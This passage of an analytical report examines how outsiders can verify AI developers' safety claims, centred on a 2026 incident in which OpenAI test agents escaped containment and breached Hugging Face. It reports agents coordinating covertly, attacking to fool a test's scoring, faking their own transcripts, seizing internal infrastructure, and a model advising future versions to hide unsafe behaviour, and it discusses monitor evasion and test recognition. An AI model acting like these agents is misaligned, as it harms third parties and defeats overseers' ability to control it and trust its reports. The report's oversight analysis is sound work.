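A dishonest provider can also make substitution much harder to detect by sending only some requests to the substitute. In the first colour example, if it sends a fifth of them, the rate of blue falls only from 50% to 44%, and the customer needs about 1,100 answers from each source instead of 40. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that tests based only on text are weak against subtle or adaptive substitution. Comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to each word works better, but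 many services don't reveal those probabilities.

### Two companies investigate one attack

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. This sequence of events comes from the two companies' accounts.

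| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | An alert leads staff to agents misusing an internal software store; staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | | A second alert leads staff to a serious compromise of the store, which they take offline |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents enter its production systems; it cuts them off on 13 July | Doesn't notice the attack |
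| 16 July | Announces the intrusion without knowing which model was responsible | |
| 17 July | | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | | A third alert shows unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced two stolen credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and makes contact |
| 21 July | | Announces that its models were responsible |

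Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could have explained the breach of Hugging Face's systems on its own. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system. It reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had records of its agents but did not at first know what they had done.

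The matching credentials are unusually good evidence because Hugging Face had replaced them before OpenAI said it had found them. They would not have been conclusive alone, since the agents had picked up some credentials that were already exposed on the internet, where another attacker could have found them. But Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account that the agents had used, and another attacker was unlikely to have left both.

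Later accounts are less independent, because by then each company knew what the other had said. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the technical timeline that Hugging Face published in late July. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face rebuilt the actions from the agents' logs on an outside machine and compared them with its own platform logs, but it referred readers to OpenAI's blog post for the first stage of the attack. The count is a minimum because it includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover.

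Some apparent discrepancies come from differences in which systems are counted or which time zone is used. Hugging Face's timeline covers about four and a half days, whereas California's attorney general describes an attack of roughly two and a half days. The shorter period fits the time the agents spent inside Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI dates the agents' escape to the internet to 8 July, and Hugging Face's first recovered action was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, which was still the evening of 8 July in California.

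Modal, the cloud company that hosted the outside machine, had its own evidence. The agents had used software that one of Modal's customers had left open to anyone. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's technology chief as saying that the company's platform was not compromised. Modal is well placed to know this, but it also has a commercial reason to say so. OpenAI's report makes the same claim, but this adds little evidence if OpenAI got it from Modal.

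Both companies corrected their accounts as they learned more. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face softened its wording about the agents looking for a test's answer key, and how OpenAI added that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach argues that dated corrections are better than silent changes. Dated corrections also let readers tell which statements a company made before it had seen the other's evidence.

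### Six days on OpenAI's premises

OpenAI then let outsiders see some of its records. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had agreed on two days on site at the end of July. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back for two more visits in August, for a total of six days. They reported their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own report.

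They reviewed more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the participants ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

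The investigation also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass a test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, so they could fool the scoring. The researchers also found that agents generally recognised the attack as outside their assigned task but joined in anyway.

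OpenAI had selected the records, so the researchers tested whether important ones were missing. They took 100 random messages and tried to find each sender among the transcripts. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board. Even if they had traced all 100 messages, up to 3% of the roughly 63,000 ordinary messages, or about 1,900, could still have come from agents they never saw. Many transcripts also had short gaps, so the researchers estimated that they could read a little over 90% of the board's activity.

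Some of the evidence was false, because agents had faked steps in at least 96 of their own transcripts. The fakes the researchers found were all small and obvious experiments, but better ones would have been harder to find. OpenAI also copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained enough control to alter it. The researchers thought agents were unlikely to have made material changes before then, but could not rule it out.

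Three people could not have read all 1,300 transcripts. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, they would total about two billion words, and three people each reading 100,000 words a day would need about 18 years to finish. The researchers therefore relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These analysis agents produced over a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data, another reported nonexistent differences between datasets, and the analysis agents tended to accept the attacking agents' view of events. The researchers saw no deliberate deception but were not confident they would have noticed it.

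METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also admitted that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting researchers in future affected some decisions about wording and redaction, but they stood by their findings.

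The agreed scope left out OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. It also covered events only up to 13 July, so the researchers did not examine the later attack on OpenAI's systems. They didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Where the two reports agree on events before 13 July, both are based on the same company's records, just as the Washington Post and the Strategic Organizing Center both analysed Amazon's filings. Hugging Face's logs are the better check on whether those records are true.

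A fuller investigation would look at how training produced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR has said this could take weeks or months, while a narrower first investigation could establish basic facts sooner.

### The delay in telling Australia

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems without OpenAI's help. An organisation with weaker monitoring may depend on the developer to tell it about an incident. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew of the access in August and notified the Australian government in September.

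The June-to-August delay could be a failure of detection, or the time it took to work through old records. By August OpenAI knew, so the delay until September has a different cause. OpenAI may have needed time to work out which system the agents had reached and whether they had seen personal data, but it could have issued a warning and noted that these points were still uncertain. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI contacted the company on the day it found the credentials, but Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret by waiting.

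To check a developer's account of a delay in reporting an incident, an investigator would need the portal's logs for the time of the first access, the developer's logs for the time of the first alert, and the government's record of when it received the notice. With only the date of the notice, outsiders can't tell whether the company took two months to find the problem or found it immediately and waited to report it.

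### Use inside the developer

A developer's own use of its models is the hardest kind of deployment to check. Outsiders can't buy access to an internal model to test its answers, and satellite images don't help. OpenAI says only a few of its staff used the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. METR's team could not query the model even on OpenAI's premises, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

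Outsiders learned about this model because its agents left traces on someone else's computers. Agents had also been using improvised message boards inside OpenAI since May, and on 19 July they gained high-level control of some of OpenAI's infrastructure. These internal events left much less evidence for outsiders to find, and the public knows about them mostly because OpenAI described them.

An assessor inside the company can also miss problems. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. Staff learned of the board again after the alert in late June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand its significance in early July. An assessor who had asked only those leaders would have got an honest but wrong answer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*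 (2026) concluded that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others.

Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that METR told Congress many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models during tests. If the monitor and the tested model come from the same family, they may share blind spots, so a monitoring log with no alerts is weaker evidence that nothing happened.

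### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he also invited anyone who knew of similar incidents to come forward, which could bring in evidence that does not pass through OpenAI.

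On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models under strict control. It also alleges that the company "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), that is more incidents than OpenAI had made public or outside researchers had found. No court has tested the allegations.

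OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson said it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He added that it would continue to work constructively with the attorney general. The complaint, however, says that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

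OpenAI's own report partly supports the allegation that it missed or ignored warnings. The company resumed its cybersecurity tests two days after its staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system, and it concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. These facts don't settle whether it knowingly endangered the public, as the state alleges. Before restarting the tests, staff had blocked the weaknesses they had found, and the agents then found another.

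The complaint is less convincing on how OpenAI learned of the attack. It says OpenAI claims to have found out only when Hugging Face told it. In OpenAI's published account, its own alert came first and its staff then contacted Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drew a similar sequence from an OpenAI conference talk, in which the company asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The complaint is right that OpenAI needed Hugging Face's answer to make the connection. Dated messages between the two companies would show who told whom, and a court can order OpenAI to produce them.

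### What a count of incidents measures

If OpenAI did give the state a figure of more than 80, that still doesn't mean its models are more dangerous than those of a company that reports five. The number of incidents a company discloses is

disclosed incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share of those disclosed

Suppose one developer has 200 incidents, detects 60% of them and discloses 70% of the ones it detects, so it reports 84. Another has 400 incidents, detects 20% of them and discloses half of the ones it detects, so it reports 40. Someone who compared only the reports would think the second developer had fewer than half as many incidents as the first, when it actually had twice as many.

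A company's incident count can also rise without any new incidents. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The disclosure followed a review of unanticipated behaviour by the company's models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A developer that had never done such a review would have had nothing to disclose, even if its agents had behaved the same way.

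Much of what the public knows about incidents at other companies also comes from those companies' own searches. NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta said they had found their AI systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have. A company that has reported nothing similar may have safer models or may not have looked for such incidents.

The count also depends on the unit. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident, or as about 700 if each agent counts separately. The complaint says that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, whereas the attorney general's office calls the attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". An agent can break the rules of a test without accessing anyone else's computer, so the two descriptions may not cover the same events. To interpret the figure, an outsider would need the list of cases, with the date, the affected system and the reason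 for inclusion for each.

Even a complete list of incidents would not give a rate without the number of test runs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the July tests alone. An assessor with access to the records could examine 300 past runs chosen at random, including runs that triggered no alert. If none contained unauthorised activity, the true rate would probably be below 1%. In a test with 30,000 agents, that could still mean up to 300 agents. Because the July agents also recruited one another, cases may be concentrated in a few tests, so the assessor would have to sample runs from many tests.

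## Checking claims about safety from inside the developer

An assessor can sample a developer's past test runs only if the developer agrees, but anyone with an account can test some claims about a released model. A customer can give it programming tasks, or ask for help with a crime and see whether it refuses. If the developer says the model always refuses, one repeatable counterexample disproves the claim. But customers can't see what the model's training rewarded or whether anyone reads the monitoring system's alerts. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to examine some of these questions from inside the company.

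### One model, two scores

Even a simple test score depends on how the tester runs the test. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar environments that people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's working memory.

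Both scores are accurate. The 62.7% is the right score to compare with other companies' models, because the standard harness doesn't favour any developer. The 99.9% shows what Astra can do with software built to suit it. It is unfair for a company to compare its own best score with a rival's standard score, even if both figures are correct.

The tester also has to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and found that the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly and passes another 20 by cheating. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if the tester drops those 20 tasks.

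METR had more access for this test than a customer gets, including access to the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works on a problem). In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

Giving outside testers more access to a finished model still leaves many risks unchecked. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a developer is using a model internally, long before release, and that many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, wants to work as an embedded assessor, so it stands to benefit if this argument is accepted. The Hugging Face attack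 still supports the argument, because most of the agents involved ran on a model that outsiders could not use.

### How much an audit can promise

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper led by Miles Brundage, proposes going well beyond such tests. In the paper, an audit means that outsiders with deep, secure access to non-public information rigorously check a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much readers can rely on an audit's conclusions.

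| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can support | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information the company provides | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | The peak of existing practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer company statements | A broader view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
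| AAL-3 | Less taken on trust than at AAL-2, across systems and company processes | More confidence about the company as a whole | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The deepest and most sceptical checks | Ruling out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Higher levels take longer and cost more because the auditor checks more things directly. A long audit can also go out of date, since a developer may change its model or safeguards within days. The paper recommends that auditors state the conditions under which their conclusions hold and automatically withdraw those conclusions when the conditions change. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters, such as how the company makes safety decisions, and use automated monitoring for things that change quickly.

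An AAL differs from the reasonable or limited assurance that a financial auditor gives because it also considers whether the company could have deceived the auditor. The paper also warns against judging a whole company by one component. A model can pass every test while the company fails to protect it from theft or leaves half of its internal use unmonitored.

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four organisations that later signed with OpenAI, had staff among the paper's many authors. All three stand to gain from a larger market for audits, although according to the paper, being listed as an author doesn't imply agreement with everything in it.

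### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI announced the agreements on 16 November 2026, the day California sued it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the assessments also support its commitments under a White House accord signed in September. The table draws on OpenAI's outline (quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi), Apollo's terms and press reports. A dash marks a term missing from these sources.

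| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models secretly work against their developer, and would anyone notice? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | How good and how complete are OpenAI's alignment tests? | What can a model's internal workings reveal during training? |
| Access | Selected models, saved training copies, training data, monitoring records | Saved copies, training and test records, monitoring records from that run | Selected models, alignment tests and results, safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
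| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | – | Six weeks; about eight more intended in early 2027 | – |
| Staff contact | People OpenAI approves; Apollo can suggest names | – | Researchers OpenAI approves in advance | – |
| Publication | Two reports, subject to redaction | Findings, subject to redaction | Findings, except on internal-only models | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
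| Payment | – | Says it takes no money from AI companies | – | – |

Alignment here means whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and a scorer rewards some of the attempts.

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, so it doesn't have to follow a script. But the scope is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour that METR had proposed, according to a footnote in OpenAI's outline. OpenAI and METR have agreed only provisionally on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, and haven't settled its scope.

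Goodfire will use its tools to help OpenAI find and fix problems during training, which is closer to consulting than to auditing. According to a report in The Information that thezvi relays, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire's findings are still those of a close collaborator.

All four assessments mainly concern a model's unintended behaviour. They don't cover theft of the model, for example, which *Frontier AI Auditing* also includes among the risks to audit. They go further than ordinary testing of a released model, and parts of them resemble AAL-2, but even together they don't examine the company as a whole.

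### What could refute Apollo's four claims

Apollo's assessment is easier to judge than a general promise to examine safety because it consists of four specific claims that evidence could contradict. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) explains that the claims concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align or control it or its successors. Apollo thinks a developer can safely continue only if it can make all four claims with confidence.

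**Training did not reward subversion.** Suppose a model attempts one task eight times during training. In six attempts it works normally and averages 0.5 points. In the other two it switches off a log that would have shown it breaking a rule, and earns 1 point each time. The overall average is 0.625, so training would encourage whatever the model did in those two attempts and discourage the normal ones. A pattern like this in the records would refute the claim, even if nobody at the company meant to reward switching off the log.

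An assessor looking for such patterns needs the records of individual attempts, the scores and the saved copies of the model. Apollo is due to get much of this. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says OpenAI had already found a worrying pattern in which GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An assessor would want to know whether attempts with these instructions earned higher scores, and what OpenAI changed after finding them.

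One repeatable test in which the model sabotages its monitor would refute the claim that strong tests do not bring out subversion. OpenAI might reply that the scenario was too artificial to matter, so it would help to agree beforehand on what makes a scenario realistic. If Apollo finds no subversion, the dispute will be over whether its tests were strong enough.

In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), Apollo and OpenAI reported how often two older models, o3 and o4-mini, withheld or distorted information relevant to their task. Special training cut the rate from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Some serious failures remained, and OpenAI warned that the models might have been getting better at recognising tests. A low rate could therefore mean that a model had become more honest, that it had learned to behave well when it recognised a test, or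 both.

A developer may claim that its models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single log of an attempt would refute this. After the July attack, it would be hard to argue that no OpenAI model had ever tried to get around the company's controls.

The claim can still be true for a narrower set of models or dates. UA.News reports that Apollo's access covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods. If the period begins in December, a finding of no attempts won't cover July. Readers of Apollo's report should first check the dates and the list of models.

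To test the claim that reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, an assessor can plant known examples among ordinary transcripts. If monitors catch 45 of 50 planted examples, the best estimate is that they catch 90% of similar ones, though with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. The five misses would be enough to refute a claim that monitors always notice such reasoning.

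Planted examples may also be easier to spot than real ones, because people wrote them to be recognisable. The assessor could instead look for cases where a model does something that requires planning while its written reasoning shows no sign of the plan. Even one clear case would show that monitors can't rely only on reading the model's reasoning.

The claims also depend on each other. If monitors miss most subversive reasoning, a lack of alerts is little evidence that subversion never happened. Examining detection early therefore makes sense, although Apollo plans to cover training first and the other three claims in its later report.

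### What Apollo can publish

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. It can also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. Apollo can tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions.

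*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. KPMG's report on Wirecard shows why this matters. The report stated its limits, so readers could see that the company was exaggerating the results.

Conversations with staff come under a stricter rule. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week in August. Apollo can't publish that on the engineer's word. It has to confirm it independently, perhaps from a gap in the monitor's records, or get an attestation (a formal statement that it is true) from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

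There are sensible reasons for this, since the engineer may be mistaken and an attestation gives readers a formal statement they can hold against the company if it turns out to be false. But the company under assessment does the confirming, which is nearly the reverse of an auditor asking a bank for external confirmation. When OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, readers won't know whether the engineer was wrong, the fact was confidential or the company was embarrassed.

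Apollo's terms are still better than some earlier ones. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to examine its monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI's staff accompanied them on site and that the OpenAI devices they used never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. The researchers couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating developers also decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose.

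### What employee-like access would mean

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Boise State Public Radio's NPR report, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, describes how the November terms differ. An ordinary employee can message a colleague or read discussions on Slack, the company's internal chat system, but if someone who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

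This rule could discourage the people Apollo most needs to hear from. An engineer with bad news about a monitor has the same reasons for caution as a factory worker whose managers can see the auditor's interviews. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also says that none of the assessors can use Slack and that only two of them seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Old Slack messages would be especially useful because employees wrote them without knowing that an assessor would read them.

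OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, says the company is providing deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the claims being assessed. According to CNA, AI companies also worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals.

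That worry is reasonable, because assessors may work with several developers and can't forget what they learn. OpenAI can reduce the risk by keeping files on its own devices, as it did in the summer pilot, but it has less control over what people say in conversation. This gives OpenAI a reason to restrict discussions of unreleased designs, but a weaker reason to find out when an engineer wants to report a safety problem.

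Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI more broadly for having the final say over much of the investigation and giving each assessor different terms. The magazine isn't neutral, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Apollo's terms support much of what it says. Different terms aren't necessarily a fault, because an assessor studying a set of tests needs less access than one looking for sabotage across the company.

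In thezvi, Mowshowitz points out a larger omission, which is that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He sees such checks as an embedded evaluator's main job. For instance, no assessor is assigned to find out whether OpenAI provided the 20% of compute it promised in 2023. Transluce may get closer to such questions in 2027, when it hopes to learn how test results affect decisions to release a model.

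Mowshowitz nevertheless calls the partners credible and the work valuable. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whom he quotes, likewise thinks METR's scope is extremely narrow but considers the collaborations a reasonable first step. On the evidence so far, OpenAI's new programme is useful but doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

### How Anthropic's arrangement compares

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises evaluators access "comparable to an employee's", which should let them follow a model through training, speak to staff, and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will lead the work. Anthropic announced this on 18 September, six days after its chief executive proposed embedded evaluators, and said that many details were still unsettled. Its promise is broader than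 OpenAI's terms but less specific, so a direct comparison favours Anthropic.

The money is easier to compare with normal auditing practice. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, though Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. If Anthropic's $1 billion all went to Accenture as fees, that would be about $200 million a year. Accenture is large enough to do without that money, but Faculty might find it much harder, just as Arthur Andersen's Houston office depended on Enron far more than the firm as a whole did.

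Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funding. METR says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, although it gets free use of their models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A monitor that isn't paid by a developer has one less reason to please it, but the monitor's staff can still be reluctant to criticise friends or former colleagues.

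The same day as Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 researchers and other specialists signed an open letter setting out what they considered the minimum. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for:

- Evaluators with full editorial control and no significant other business with AI developers
- Several evaluation organisations, which can say publicly where they disagree
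- Open reporting, with only time-limited redactions for specific reasons, and unfiltered access to the company's board
- Protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report
- Access equal to that of the company's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff

OpenAI does well on the number of organisations, and its ban on redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable partly supports open reporting. Its approved lists of staff fall short of the access condition. The access Anthropic has promised comes closer to meeting that condition, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic plans to add other evaluators. But Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so any significant work it does with Anthropic's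 products would conflict with the independence condition.

Transluce's chief executive signed the letter in a personal capacity two months before his organisation accepted narrower terms. Assessors may reasonably take limited access now in the hope of getting more later, but OpenAI and other developers could come to treat these terms as normal.

### The dismissal of three researchers

About six weeks before the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, OpenAI told the news agency AFP on 1 October that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. OpenAI said the case included work with an external organisation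 that evaluates AI models.

The researchers give a different explanation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak says the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He says talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

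In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three said they feared the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the letter also says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but it didn't describe the breach. It denied that it had dismissed anyone for raising concerns and said it forgives mistakes made in good faith. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement.

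Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a rule about information, and the company can enforce that rule more harshly because the employee is a critic. To find out, an investigator would need the policy, the messages, and records of how OpenAI had treated other people who shared similar material. METR should have copies of whatever Korbak sent it, so OpenAI isn't the only possible source, though a confidentiality agreement might prevent METR from showing them to anyone.

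Whatever the reason for them, the dismissals affect the new assessments. A researcher on Apollo's approved list now knows that OpenAI dismissed METR's main contact, apparently over his dealings with METR, and hasn't publicly explained what he did wrong. Clear written rules on what staff may tell an assessor would protect OpenAI's secrets and make it safer for staff to answer questions.

### How much a clean result is worth

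Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious tendency towards subversion. If the assessment never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, then

P(problem | clean result) = 0.2 × (1 − *d*) ÷ (0.2 × (1 − *d*) + 0.8)

where *d* is the chance that the assessment would find a problem that exists. With *d* at 90%, a clean result lowers the probability of a problem from 20% to about 2%. With *d* at 50% it lowers it to 11%, and with *d* at 10% only to 18%. Nobody knows *d* for most tests of subversion, because researchers have few confirmed real cases to measure it with.

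Models that recognise tests can make *d* very low. A model that would attempt subversion in 2% of suitable situations has about a 0.2% chance of passing 300 tests without an attempt if it can't tell a test from real use. If it recognises 95% of the tests and behaves well in those, the chance rises to 74%. Running more tests of the same kind would help, but less than finding tests the model doesn't recognise.

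Embedded assessors can partly avoid this problem by examining records of real internal work, which the model had less reason to treat as a test. They can also examine copies of the model from early in training, before it became good at recognising tests. Both methods rely on material that OpenAI selects and supplies. An assessor can check for gaps, for example by asking for the company's full list of training runs and comparing it with cloud bills, but all four assessors would miss a training run that was left off every list.

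A narrow scope can also make a result sound more reassuring than it is. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 9 July 2026, that found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the models tested for comparison. Two days later, agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, and a small share of them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't prove Apollo wrong, because Apollo had only compared the model with others, and fooling a test's scorer is not quite the same as the catastrophic scheming it was looking for. But its finding is reassuring only if the earlier models were safe.

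Finding a problem is often stronger evidence than finding none. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood found several ways for agents to get around OpenAI's monitoring and security restrictions. These findings hold even if the researchers missed other flaws. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

It will take time to learn whether the November agreements produce evidence of this quality. Apollo didn't say when its four months would begin. If both assessments began with the announcement, Transluce's six weeks will end at the end of December and Apollo's four months in mid-March 2027. The reports will be most useful if they include the number of planted problems the assessors' methods caught, so that readers can estimate *d*.

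## How monitors are combined, and the laws that give them access

The assessors inside OpenAI will see records that other outsiders can't, but OpenAI supplies nearly all of them. A cloud host, an engineer or a regulator may hold a record that contradicts what the assessors see. To combine this evidence, monitors need rules for comparing it and usually a law that requires the company to answer their questions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, has decades of experience with this.

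### Five kinds of evidence about plutonium

Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and where they keep it. IAEA inspectors visit the declared sites, measure the material and compare it with the site's records. Seals and cameras show whether anyone moved it between visits. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths, because work with plutonium or uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify years later. The agency also studies satellite images, and other governments can give it intelligence.

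An operator can make a site's books match the material there by hiding unrecorded material elsewhere. Particles can reveal work that the books leave out, but only where inspectors can take samples. Satellite images cover places that inspectors can't enter, but they rarely show what is happening inside buildings.

### North Korea's 90 grams

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, but its inspection agreement took effect only in April 1992. In May it declared about 90 grams of plutonium, when a bomb takes several kilograms. It said it had separated the plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

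Inspectors took samples at the plant in Yongbyon where the separation had happened. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, slowly turns into americium-241. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then gives the date of the separation. Counting atoms,

years since separation ≈ 20.6 × ln(1 + americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241)

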